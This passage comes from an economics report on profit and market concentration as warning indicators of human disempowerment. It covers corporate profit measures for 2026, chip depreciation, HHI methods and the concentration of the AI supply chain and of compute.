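Missing capital is a fairly good explanation for recent decades. Since 1970, it would have to be worth between half a year's and two years' output, which is moderately more than other economists have estimated. For the 1960s, however, it would have to be worth about three years' output and make up more than half of all capital. That seems implausible for an economy that relied heavily on steel mills and car plants, although Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that constructing the series differently might reduce the amount of missing capital required.

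To test the required return as an explanation, they fixed pure profit at 6% of business value added and calculated what return would make the accounts balance. That return ranged from a little over 5% to a little over 10% across the whole period, and it did not fall after the 1980s as government bond yields did. They find this explanation the most promising because it gives the most stable history, but they can't explain why investors came to demand so much more from companies than from the government. The obvious candidate is an increase in the risk premium, the extra return that investors want for holding shares.

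Barkai's tests indicate how large that increase would have to be. With a constant risk premium of 5% over short-term government debt, the profit share rose by 15.4 points. If the premium had instead risen by 3 points between 1984 and 2014, the profit share would still have risen by 10 points. By linear extrapolation, the premium would have had to rise by more than 8 points to eliminate the rise in the profit share. Most of the studies Barkai cites find that the premium was flat or falling. Karabarbounis and Neiman cite one that finds a dramatic rise after 2000, but acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Some of the increase in pure profit since the 1980s is probably real, but Barkai's estimate of 13.5 points probably overstates it.

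The explanations have different implications for policy. Stronger competition policy can reduce pure profit, but it can do little about income that compensates investors for risk or for capital that the statistics miss. The distinction matters less for disempowerment, because in all three cases the income goes to the owners of firms.

### Corporate profits in 2026

No official agency publishes pure profit. BEA's main measure, "profits from current production", is what US corporations earn before income tax. It excludes gains that come only from a rise in the price of goods in stock, and it uses BEA's own estimate of depreciation instead of the amount companies claim for tax purposes.

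In September 2026 Roytburg reported that corporate margins had reached a record 14.9% of GDP. GSFM's *Corporate Profits Before Taxes As A Share Of Nominal GDP* (2026), an investment firm's note, shows that this number is BEA's profit measure divided by GDP. A margin is profit divided by sales, so the number isn't a margin. In the economy of the mill and the bakery, GDP was $100, but the two firms' sales came to $140 because the bakery bought $40 of flour. A profit of $14 would be 14% of GDP and a margin of 10%.

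The 14.9% includes the return that shareholders require as well as pure profit, because BEA subtracts depreciation and the interest that companies pay but not that return. A company that replaces debt with shares therefore reports a higher profit without earning any more from its customers. The figure also includes what US corporations earn abroad, which is not part of GDP.

In August, BEA's *Corporate Profits* put second-quarter profits at an annual rate of $4,827 billion, or 14.9% of GDP. Five weeks later, at the end of September, BEA lowered the estimate to $4,710 billion, or about 14.5% of GDP. Profits then rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This brought them to about $4,916 billion, again about 14.9% of GDP.

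Other published figures for corporate profits use different definitions. *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026) gives 13.4% of GDP for the third quarter. *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the underlying amounts, $4.42 trillion compared with $3.59 trillion a year earlier. The earlier amount matches FRED's *Corporate Profits After Tax (without IVA and CCAdj)*, which subtracts income tax but leaves out BEA's adjustments for inventories and depreciation. The economist Dean Baker reports a third figure.

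| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Profits from current production, before tax | about 14.9% |
| Profits after tax, without BEA's adjustments | 13.4% |
| Profits after tax, as reported by Baker | 12.2% |

All three are high by historical standards. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) puts the after-tax profit share at 5.8% in 2000, less than half its present level.

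Some of the jump in 2026 may be temporary. First Trust's *Real GDP growth in Q2 was unrevised at a 1.5% annual rate* (2026), another investment firm's commentary, warns that tariff refunds and SpaceX's stock market flotation may have artificially raised second-quarter profits. Groundwork Collaborative's *Trump’s Policies Punish Working Families As Corporations Cash Out* (2026) also points to the refunds, but this advocacy group complains that companies had already passed the tariffs on to customers.

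AI is clearly part of the increase, but other industries contributed too. Baker finds that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits in computers and electronics roughly quadrupled. Profits in chemicals, which includes drugs, grew almost as much, and those in fossil fuels grew almost sevenfold, while GDP grew by 53.5%.

It is harder to tell whether pure profit has also reached a record. One clue is that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations rose after the pandemic and was above its historical norm through the first quarter of 2026, according to Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes. If companies were earning more only because they had more recorded capital, the return on that capital would not have risen.

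Updating Barkai's calculation would be useful because borrowing has become more expensive. The pattern Karabarbounis and Neiman found implies that the measured profit share should fall when real interest rates rise. If the share has risen instead, their main reason for doubting that the income left after labor and capital costs is profit would be weaker.

### How the AI boom affects measured profit

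AI investment makes the cost of capital harder to estimate, partly because it is uncertain how long the chips will last. Suppose a company starts buying $60 billion of chips every year and spreads the cost of each purchase evenly over the chips' expected life. The table shows the depreciation it subtracts from its profit each year, in billions of dollars.

| Assumed chip life | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
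|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Three years | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the third year, the company's profit is $30 billion higher if it assumes its chips last six years. By the sixth year the assumption makes no difference to profit, because the company is replacing chips as fast as it writes them off. Barkai's finding that depreciation rates hardly matter comes from thirty years of fairly gradual investment, so it is weak evidence about a boom in which most of the chips are new.

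The chips might keep working for six years but lose most of their value in three if newer chips do the same job with much less electricity. BEA uses its own depreciation rates instead of the companies', but these may not reflect that faster loss either because, as Barkai notes, BEA assumes with few exceptions that the rate for each type of asset stays constant over time.

An expected fall in prices makes capital more expensive, because the capital-cost formula subtracts expected price gains and a fall is a negative gain. If investors require 8%, chips depreciate by 20% a year and the price of equivalent computing power drops by 15%, a year's use of the chips costs 43% of their value. In the earlier example of an economy with $200 of capital and a cost rate of 10%, if $50 of the capital is now chips at 43%, capital cost rises from $20 to $36.50 and pure profit falls from $25 to $8.50. The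 total value of the capital hasn't changed, so an economist who kept using the old average rate would still calculate $25 of pure profit, almost three times the actual amount.

Rapid investment also raises reported profits because a chip company records its profit when it sells the chips, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. If chips that cost $40 to make sell for $100, and the buyer writes them off over five years, the seller's profit rises by $60 in the first year and the buyer's falls by only $20. Their combined profit is $40 higher before the chips have earned anything. The effect could be substantial, since GSFM reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, up 106% in a year. The effect reverses if orders slow, because buyers keep writing off old chips while the seller makes fewer new sales.

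Estimates of pure profit can move the other way. A data center still under construction adds nothing to output, but if it is already counted in the capital stock, the formula subtracts a full year's capital cost for it. During a building boom, reported profit could therefore overstate lasting profitability while estimated pure profit understates it.

The cost of training AI models is a further complication. A developer spends heavily on computing and staff for some months, then sells access to the finished model for perhaps a year or two. The training spending is economically an investment, but company accounts generally treat it as a running expense. Under this treatment, a developer with $30 billion of revenue, $15 billion of costs for serving customers, and $25 billion of spending on new models would report a loss of $10 billion.

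If the training is counted as investment instead, the adjustment Barkai uses for unrecorded capital adds back the $25 billion and subtracts the yearly cost of the models the developer already has. If those models are worth $20 billion and cost 60% of their value per year, because they go out of date so quickly, the adjustment subtracts $12 billion and turns the loss into a pure profit of $3 billion. If the models lost value faster and the yearly cost were 90%, the developer would still be losing $3 billion. The national accounts may already capture some of this spending, because BEA counts software and research as investment.

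An agency using pure profit as an indicator could publish it as a range, calculated with chip lives of three and six years and two or three required rates of return, and keep those assumptions fixed between releases. The range would be wide, but a rise at both ends would still be informative.

### Influence without profit

Even a perfect measure of pure profit could miss an AI developer that is becoming powerful. Suppose the developer charges $8 for a service that costs $12 to provide. Banks, hospitals and government departments rebuild their work around it and let go of the people who used to do that work. The developer loses $4 on every sale, which slightly lowers the national profit share. Some years later, when customers can no longer easily switch to another provider or go back to their old way of working, it raises the price to $16. The profit share rises only after the developer has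 gained the kind of control over essential infrastructure that Stead and Hobbs describe.

Investors cover an AI developer's early losses because they expect later profits. The price they pay for a stake might therefore give an earlier warning than the developer's accounts, although investors can be badly wrong about which companies will become indispensable.

Part of an AI developer's loss may also be another company's profit. If the developer rents its computing power, its largest expense is revenue for a cloud company. National corporate profits can therefore reach a record while the companies that make the best-known AI systems lose money.

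On the other hand, many companies lose money because they are weak. A developer may be selling below cost because three competitors offer a model that is nearly as good, which gives its customers bargaining power. A developer in a strong position could report the same loss. It would be more useful to know whether customers leave when the developer raises its price, and whether revenue from its existing models covers the cost of running them. A developer that earns money on each sale and loses it on training the next model could become profitable if it stopped investing, but one that loses money on each sale still has to find out whether its customers would stay at a higher price.

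## Measuring concentration in product markets

An AI developer's customers are more likely to stay after a price increase if few other firms sell something similar. Economists summarize this competition with measures of concentration, which they can calculate from each firm's sales without estimating capital costs. But the results depend on which firms they count as part of the same market. For the United States, different but fairly reasonable choices give opposite trends in concentration.

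### The top-four share and the HHI

The top-four share, often written C4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the top-four share is 100% and the HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, here 3.3. Dividing the HHI by 100 gives the percentage chance that two randomly chosen dollars went to the same firm, here 30%. *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2022) uses this second interpretation.

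Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the HHI picks up changes that the top-four share misses. If the two smallest firms in the example merge, the HHI rises to 3,400 and the top-four share stays at 100%. The top-four share would also be 100% if one firm had 97% of sales and three others had 1% each, but the HHI would be 9,412. US antitrust agencies now treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper on the AI supply chain. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

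### Where a market begins and ends

The economist has to decide which products, which places and which owners belong together before calculating anything.

Most US research takes its product boundaries from the Economic Census, which groups goods by how firms make them. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, point out that this puts soda cans in the same industry as paint cans but not soda bottles. Another Census industry includes deodorant, mouthwash and hair dye. Such broad categories can hide monopolies. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, imagine a drug industry in which each disease has a single patented treatment. With fifty equally common diseases and a different company behind each drug, every patient would face a monopolist, but the industry's HHI would be only 200.

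Antitrust agencies define a market as the smallest group of products whose prices a single seller could profitably raise by a small but significant amount. This test requires detailed data on prices and quantities, so nobody can apply it to the whole economy.

Measuring concentration by brand can understate it, because one company can sell under many names. Benkard and colleagues' data for 2006 include 22 brands of motor oil, most of which belonged to three oil companies. If four companies each owned five brands, and each brand had 5% of the market, the HHI would be 500 by brand but 2,500 by owner.

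Concentration can rise nationally while falling in every local market. In a hypothetical country of ten equal-sized towns, each town has its own monopoly hardware store. Every store has 10% of national sales, so the national HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000, and the HHI within each town is 10,000. A national chain then takes half of the sales in every town. The chain now has 50% of the national market and each local store has 5%, so the national HHI rises to 2,500 + 250, or 2,750. Each town now has two stores with 50% of sales each, so the HHI within each town falls to 5,000.

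| | National HHI | Local HHI | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten local monopolists | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| A chain takes half of every town | 2,750 | 5,000 | 11 |
| A second chain replaces all the local stores | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

The first chain gives shoppers a choice they didn't have before, even though the national HHI nearly triples. The second chain leaves the local HHI unchanged, but it reduces the number of owners who set prices, hire staff and buy machines across the country from eleven to two.

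Antitrust economists usually prefer the local figure for an industry like this, which is right for their purposes because a shopper can't easily use a store 500 miles away. The national figure is better for judging how many people direct an industry, so it is useful in a warning system for disempowerment, even though much of the antitrust literature regards it as misleading.

### National and local trends

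Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, argue that something like the arrival of the first chain happened across much of the US economy. They calculated the HHI for about 15,000 narrow industries between 1990 and 2014, using the National Establishment Time Series (NETS), a commercial database. National concentration rose while average local concentration fell. Local concentration fell fastest when they defined local markets most narrowly. Industries in which it fell accounted for 78% of employment.

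The largest firm in each industry contributed to both trends by opening in new places. Weighted by employment, it was present in 5.4% of local markets in 1990 and 15.5% in 2014. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI for its industry in that ZIP code fell by about 1,500 points and stayed lower for at least seven years. Some rivals closed, but the number of establishments still rose by about three for every four Walmart openings.

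This result depends heavily on the quality of the data. Ryan Decker (2020), a Federal Reserve economist who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that NETS contains estimated rather than reported sales for 95% of the establishments of multi-location firms. The estimates seem to follow the number of employees, so Decker thinks the paper is probably measuring concentration in employment. The database may also keep listing businesses for years after they close. If a hardware store closes because a chain has arrived but stays in the data, the town appears more competitive than it is.

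Smith and Ocampo used confidential Census records of what each store sold and found a different pattern in retail. Between 1992 and 2012, the national HHI for a typical product category rose from 130 to 430, and the local HHI from 640 to 860. Local concentration increased in 72% of commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. When they grouped stores by industry instead of by product, local concentration rose almost six times as much. Walmart sells groceries but is classified in a different industry from grocery stores, so the industry figures leave out some of its competitors.

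Their data also show a pattern like the one in the ten-towns example. Fewer than 350 retailers operated in at least 50 commuting zones, and together these firms increased their share of national sales from 34% to 58%. But their average share of each local market rose only from 3.2% to 3.4%.

Other researchers have also found falling local employment concentration outside retail, but much of the fall seems to come from employment shifting between industries. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, found that average local employment concentration fell by 5% between 1992 and 2017, but would have risen by about 9% if each industry had kept its 1992 share of employment. Employment shifted from manufacturing, where a few plants dominate a county, to services such as hair salons, where many small businesses compete. Within a given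 industry and county, concentration in both jobs and sales rose.

The rise in national concentration is therefore much better established than the fall in local concentration. But Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues are right that national concentration can rise without local concentration rising too. An agency that publishes a local average should also publish a version with fixed industry weights, so that a shift from factories to hair salons doesn't look like stronger competition.

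### Markets as buyers see them

Benkard and colleagues measured concentration using an annual consumer survey instead of Census categories. The survey asks roughly 25,000 Americans which brands they buy, and the researchers matched those brands to the companies that owned them. Their main results cover 336 consumer markets, from chewing gum to car insurance, and include imports, which Census production data leave out.

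These markets are much more concentrated than Census industries, but their concentration has fallen. The median local HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, and the proportion of markets above 2,500 fell from 47.1% to 39%. In new cars, the HHI fell from 2,506 to 1,325, but in car rental, where several companies merged, it rose from 1,451 to 3,788.

When the researchers combined the same markets into 19 broad sectors, concentration rose. A likely explanation is that large companies expanded into neighboring products, much as the hardware chain expanded into new towns. For example, Procter & Gamble, already the largest owner of consumer brands in the survey, started selling rubber gloves. It took sales from the leading glove brand, which made the glove market less concentrated but made a very large company slightly larger.

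The survey has gaps that matter for a warning system. It records whether people bought a brand but usually not how much they spent, and it covers few goods that businesses sell to each other. Boeing and Oracle don't appear in it, and neither would a company that sold AI systems only to banks and hospitals. The findings are good evidence that shoppers in many ordinary markets have more choice than they did in 1994, but they are much weaker evidence about business suppliers, where dependence on AI might develop first.

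### A century of growing concentration

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, measured how much of all corporate activity takes place in the largest companies, without dividing it into product markets. They digitized tables that the US tax authority has published since 1918, which group corporations by size. The tables don't identify individual firms, so the researchers couldn't calculate an HHI and instead estimated the shares held by the top 1% and top 0.1% of corporations.

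| Share of the largest US corporations | Early figure | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, by assets | 70% (1931) | 97% |
| Top 0.1%, by assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% |
| Top 1%, by sales | 60% (1959) | 80% |

The increase came mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale. Recent events alone, such as weaker antitrust enforcement since the 1980s or the growth of the internet, therefore can't easily explain the whole increase.

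The long rise in concentration also makes the figure hard to use as an alarm. Concentration rose in the decades after the Second World War, when unions were strong and the labor share was fairly stable, and also in the decades since 2000, when the labor share fell. A new high is close to normal, so a rise much faster than the long-run trend would be more informative. The asset share of the top 1% can't provide even that signal, because it has only 3 percentage points left to rise.

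The top 1% is also a large group. It included about 4,600 US corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010. Kwon and colleagues checked that the share of a fixed number of businesses, the 5,000 largest, followed a similar trend to the share of the top 0.1%. But they note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. The century-long rise is therefore evidence that large firms have displaced medium-sized ones, but not good evidence that a few companies are taking over the economy.

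### Superstar firms and the labor share

Concentration could be connected to the labor share even if competition hasn't weakened. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) propose that globalization and new technology have helped the most productive firms in each industry win sales from the rest. These "superstar" firms need less labor for each dollar of output, so the industry's labor share falls as they grow.

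Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay 70% of their value added to workers, and one very productive firm pays 40%. If the productive firm accounts for 20% of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share is 64%. If the firm's share of value added grows to 50%, the labor share drops to 55%, although no firm has changed the share it pays to workers.

Autor and colleagues found in Economic Census records from 1982 onward that most of the decline in the labor share came from sales moving between firms, as expected if superstars are responsible. If firms in general were gaining power over prices or wages, the labor share should fall at the typical firm. The labor share also fell further in industries where concentration rose more, and those industries had faster productivity growth.

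*A Celebration of Concentration*, an article in the antitrust publication The Sling, objects that a firm's labor share isn't fixed. It describes a concert promoter that pays its workers 30% of revenue, buys a rival that pays 40%, and uses non-compete agreements to stop the workers from moving to a third promoter that pays 50%. The workers then have to accept 20%. In this example, the labor share falls partly within the surviving firm, so the test that Autor and colleagues used should detect some of the decline. But the test can't show why the largest firms had low labor shares to begin with. They might be more efficient or might already have had power over prices and wages.

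The relationship between concentration and competition may have changed over time. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration*, find that rising concentration coincided with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms in the 1990s, but with weaker competition and higher barriers to entry after 2000.

The superstar account is much more reassuring about competition than about disempowerment. If AI makes the best firms even more productive with fewer workers, income could shift away from labor while prices fall and antitrust agencies find nothing to object to. Under this account, concentration and the labor share also aren't independent indicators, so a warning system that treated simultaneous movements in both as separate warnings could be counting the same cause twice.

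### Why concentration is a poor measure of market power

Shapiro and Yurukoglu imagine a market in which the top-four share has grown from 50% to 90% in ten years. The concentration figure would be the same whether customers gained because the leading firms made better products at lower prices, or lost because those firms bought their competitors and then raised prices.

Concentration can even rise because competition has become fiercer. If a website lets shoppers compare the prices of fifty sellers, most of them may buy from the two cheapest, and many of the others will close. Kwon and colleagues cite a review by the economist Chad Syverson for the point that higher concentration can go with either more or less competition, and that markups are a better guide to market power. Their own data fit this point, since concentration rose over a century while profits as a share of sales showed no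 long-run trend. Low concentration can also be misleading, because many small firms can charge monopoly prices if they all use the same pricing algorithm, as The Sling points out.

Shapiro and Yurukoglu also think the Census figures are too low to be alarming. Between 1982 and 2012, the median top-four share rose from about 39% to 43% in manufacturing and from about 11% to 14% in services. A market in which the four largest firms have 14% of sales must contain at least 29 firms. However, they also consider Census industries far too broad. This weakens their argument, because if the categories are wrong, neither the low shares nor the increase is reliable evidence about concentration.

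The Sling complains that their standard of proof could never be met, and compares it to refusing to accept climate change until someone has measured every millimeter of the earth. That seems unfair, because Benkard and colleagues measured hundreds of narrow markets and could have found an increase in concentration. The complaint is more reasonable for business suppliers and local services, for which nobody has comparable data.

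Concentration is still relevant to prices. Smith and Ocampo used a standard model of competition to estimate that rising local concentration explains between a quarter and a third of the 6-point increase in retailers' gross margins between 1993 and 2012. Shapiro (2017) told the US Senate that mergers between rivals are likely to harm competition if they significantly raise concentration and leave a market highly concentrated. In a carefully defined market, the HHI is fairly informative when a merger is known to have raised concentration. Shapiro and Yurukoglu accept that economy-wide data can be a valuable "early warning system" for changes in industry structure, as long as somebody then investigates the cause.

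### Size and political influence

The cause of concentration may matter less for political power. A company that became enormous by serving its customers well can afford as many lobbyists as one that bought all its rivals. Shapiro and Yurukoglu call political power critically important but leave it out of their analysis because, they say, it requires different evidence and governments control it with different policies, such as rules on lobbying and campaign finance. The Sling replies that blocking mergers and breaking up companies also limits their political influence.

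Akimitsu summarizes an argument by the economist Luigi Zingales that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. On this view, how a firm became large matters somewhat, because a firm with high profits to defend has more reason to lobby than one with thin margins. But a firm that grew through efficiency can later have high profits to defend too. The argument is plausible, though it leaves open how much influence a given increase in size would bring.

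Neither the HHI nor the top-four share is well suited to this purpose. If one firm makes all of the country's diving-helmet windows, that market has an HHI of 10,000, but it is worth perhaps a few million dollars and gives the firm little political influence. A company with 10% of every market in the country would add only 100 points to each market's HHI, but it would receive a tenth of all business revenue.

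For political influence, a better measure would be the share of the whole economy held by a small, fixed number of companies, perhaps the largest 20. This avoids the dispute over market boundaries. The share should use value added, because adding up sales counts the same output more than once. If the bakery in the earlier example bought the mill, their combined sales would drop from $140 to $100, but their combined value added would stay the same. Companies rarely publish their value added, but an analyst can approximate it by adding pay, operating profit and depreciation. The hardest part is separating domestic from foreign activity, because the largest companies report much of their business only as a worldwide total.

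## Measuring concentration in the AI industry and among AI users

An AI service depends on several markets. Equipment makers build the machines that produce advanced chips, and chip companies design and assemble the processors. Cloud companies install the processors in data centers and rent them out, developers train models on them, and software firms build applications on the models. These markets differ so much in concentration that one figure for "the AI industry" would mean little. Similarly, if fifty equal-sized bakeries bought all their flour from one mill, the HHI would be 200 for bread and 10,000 for flour.

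The designers of a warning system also need to know how AI affects concentration in the industries that use it, such as retail and insurance, which make up far more of the economy than AI suppliers do.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu collected market shares for most of these stages and calculated an HHI where the data allowed. The table also includes estimates of compute ownership from the research group Epoch AI and a user count from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

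| Stage | Measure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | HHI | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Chip design software | HHI | 2,030 | Akimitsu |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | HHI | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | HHI | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| AI processors | Largest firm's share | 86% | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | HHI | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
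| Ownership of compute | Share of five companies | 71% | Epoch AI |
| Models | HHI of use on one platform | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| Applications | OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines used to print the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the chip packaging. The markets for cloud services and AI models both score below 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the US threshold for high concentration. The model figure is from July 2026 and the user count is from September, but the chip and cloud figures are for 2025.

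Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source lists separately, so each HHI is a minimum. If three unlisted firms each had 10% of the cloud market, its HHI would be 1,710, just below the threshold instead of well below it.

Nvidia's 86% share of AI processors depends on whether chips that companies make for themselves count. Sales figures leave out most of Google's chips, because Google mainly uses them itself or rents them out. Google's chips have the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to Epoch AI, out of the equivalent of roughly 20 million worldwide, so Nvidia can't supply more than about 80% of the world's AI computing power.

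Data on concentration is weakest for AI applications. A user count doesn't show how many users also use a competitor's product, or how easily they could leave. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that companies could dominate AI applications through default settings and by bundling AI with products people already use.

### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI converts every AI chip into the number of H100 processors with the same peak speed. On this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives lower figures, about two-thirds and 60%. The level is therefore uncertain by several points, but both sets of figures show an increase.

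The HHI makes the same market look fairly open. Google owns roughly 25%, and the other four companies own about 46% together. If none of the four is larger than Google and all owners outside the five are small, the HHI is between about 1,150 and 1,700, depending on how the four divide their 46%. The combined share of the five companies is more useful for a warning system because it shows how few boards of directors control most of the world's AI hardware.

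Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns compute rather than who uses it, so it attributes rented chips to the cloud company even if an AI developer uses them around the clock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
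|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million, a little under 40% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates was in operation at the time. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran systems such as those that choose advertisements for Google and Meta. If the five developers' share rose, more of the world's compute would be going to the most advanced AI, even if ownership didn't change.

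Capital spending can give an earlier signal, because companies announce their plans before the chips are running. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, they could spend $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The OECD cites a forecast of only $660 billion for five companies.

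OpenAI, by comparison, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, less than a quarter of Amazon's capital budget. The comparison is rough because Amazon's total includes warehouses. Spending figures can also be too low, since a company can keep some of a project's cost out of its own budget when outside investors own part of the project, as they will with Meta's planned Hyperion data center.

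### Competition among models

Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra thought the market for the most advanced models might become extremely concentrated. Their reasons, according to *AI monopolies* in *Economic Policy*, were that the cost of training the best models was doubling every six months and that newcomers were running out of free data.

So far, the number of serious competitors has grown. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best model at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and that a model typically kept its place for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

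In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found similar turnover on OpenRouter, a platform where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. A monthly HHI can't detect this turnover, because it would be the same whether one company always had half the market or three companies took turns having half.

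The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another useful measure. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A customer who switches to an open-weight model to avoid a price increase therefore gives up about three months of progress. If the lag grew to two years, closed developers could charge much more. The comparison leaves out models that developers keep for internal use, so closed developers' real lead may be longer.

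Several details in Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that competition is weaker than the turnover implies. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took users from older Sonnet models, which changes the leading model but not the leading company. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while almost all new entrants released open models. In Microsoft's records through mid-2025, about half of business customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. These customers may have found a model they liked, but a business that has never used an alternative could find it hard to switch quickly.

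OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and programmers, so its market shares don't represent all AI use. OpenRouter also measures those shares in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, rather than dollars. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there in July 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost roughly 90% less than closed models of similar ability. If that price gap held between the Chinese models and all the others, the Chinese models' 66% of use would be only about 16% of spending. An HHI based on revenue could therefore be quite different from Akimitsu's figure of 1,150, and revenue matters more for judging who is gaining economic power.

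The result also changes if the unit is the country. Akimitsu counted the most advanced models by their developers' country and found that the HHI rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to a provisional 5,540 in 2026, with nearly all of the models coming from the United States and China.

### Companies that are less independent than they look

Market shares count Anthropic, Google and Amazon as separate competitors in AI models, even though Anthropic rents most of its compute from the other two and Amazon has invested $8 billion in it. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents data center capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and some of those customers design competing chips.

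These ties can weaken competition without a merger. If a cloud company owns 15% of a developer and uses its own model to win a customer who would have brought that developer $100 of profit, the cloud company loses $15 on its investment, so it has slightly less reason to compete for the customer. When a cloud company is short of chips, it also decides which cloud customers get them first, and some of those customers may be its rivals.

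The compute estimates give a rough sense of how much this could matter. If the five developers in the table were the whole market, the HHI of their compute use would be about 2,220. Treating Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a single firm raises it to about 3,220. This overstates their ties, since Anthropic also rents from Amazon and competes with Google for customers, but an agency could publish both numbers as a range. To decide which companies to group together, the agency would need a record of investments, exclusive contracts and minimum purchase commitments. Indices that combine several sources of an AI company's power need much of the same information.

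Counting sellers can mislead for a similar reason. A business can buy Anthropic's models from several cloud companies, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same wherever they are sold, probably because the developer's contracts require it. Prices for the same open model varied widely between hosts.

### What a chokepoint measure adds

The HHI doesn't show what would happen if the largest supplier raised its price or stopped selling. Akimitsu separates these two threats by looking at the input's share of the final product's cost:

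percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal that some chips require. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only 0.9% more. But a factory couldn't make the chip without gallium. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

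A chokepoint measure should estimate how much production would stop if a supplier withdrew, and for how long. Suppose two suppliers each make 90% of a different essential part, so both markets have an HHI of at least 8,100. If rivals could replace the first supplier's output after one month, customers would lose less than a month's worth of parts. If rivals needed three years to replace the second supplier's output, customers would lose more than 32 months' worth. Stockpiles would reduce the loss in both cases.

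This also picks up bottlenecks unrelated to market share. No company dominates US electricity generation, but Akimitsu reports that a new power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. Data centers can't expand without power, even if many firms are willing to sell it.

A high concentration reading doesn't necessarily mean that humans are losing influence. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can regulate compute more easily than other inputs partly because so few companies produce it. If a government wanted to slow down AI development, it could supervise a single maker of lithography machines far more easily than fifty. But the same chokepoint would be dangerous if it were controlled by someone trying to exclude everyone else from advanced AI. A warning system therefore needs to record both how narrow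 each chokepoint is and who controls it, including which government has authority over the company.

### Concentration among firms that use AI

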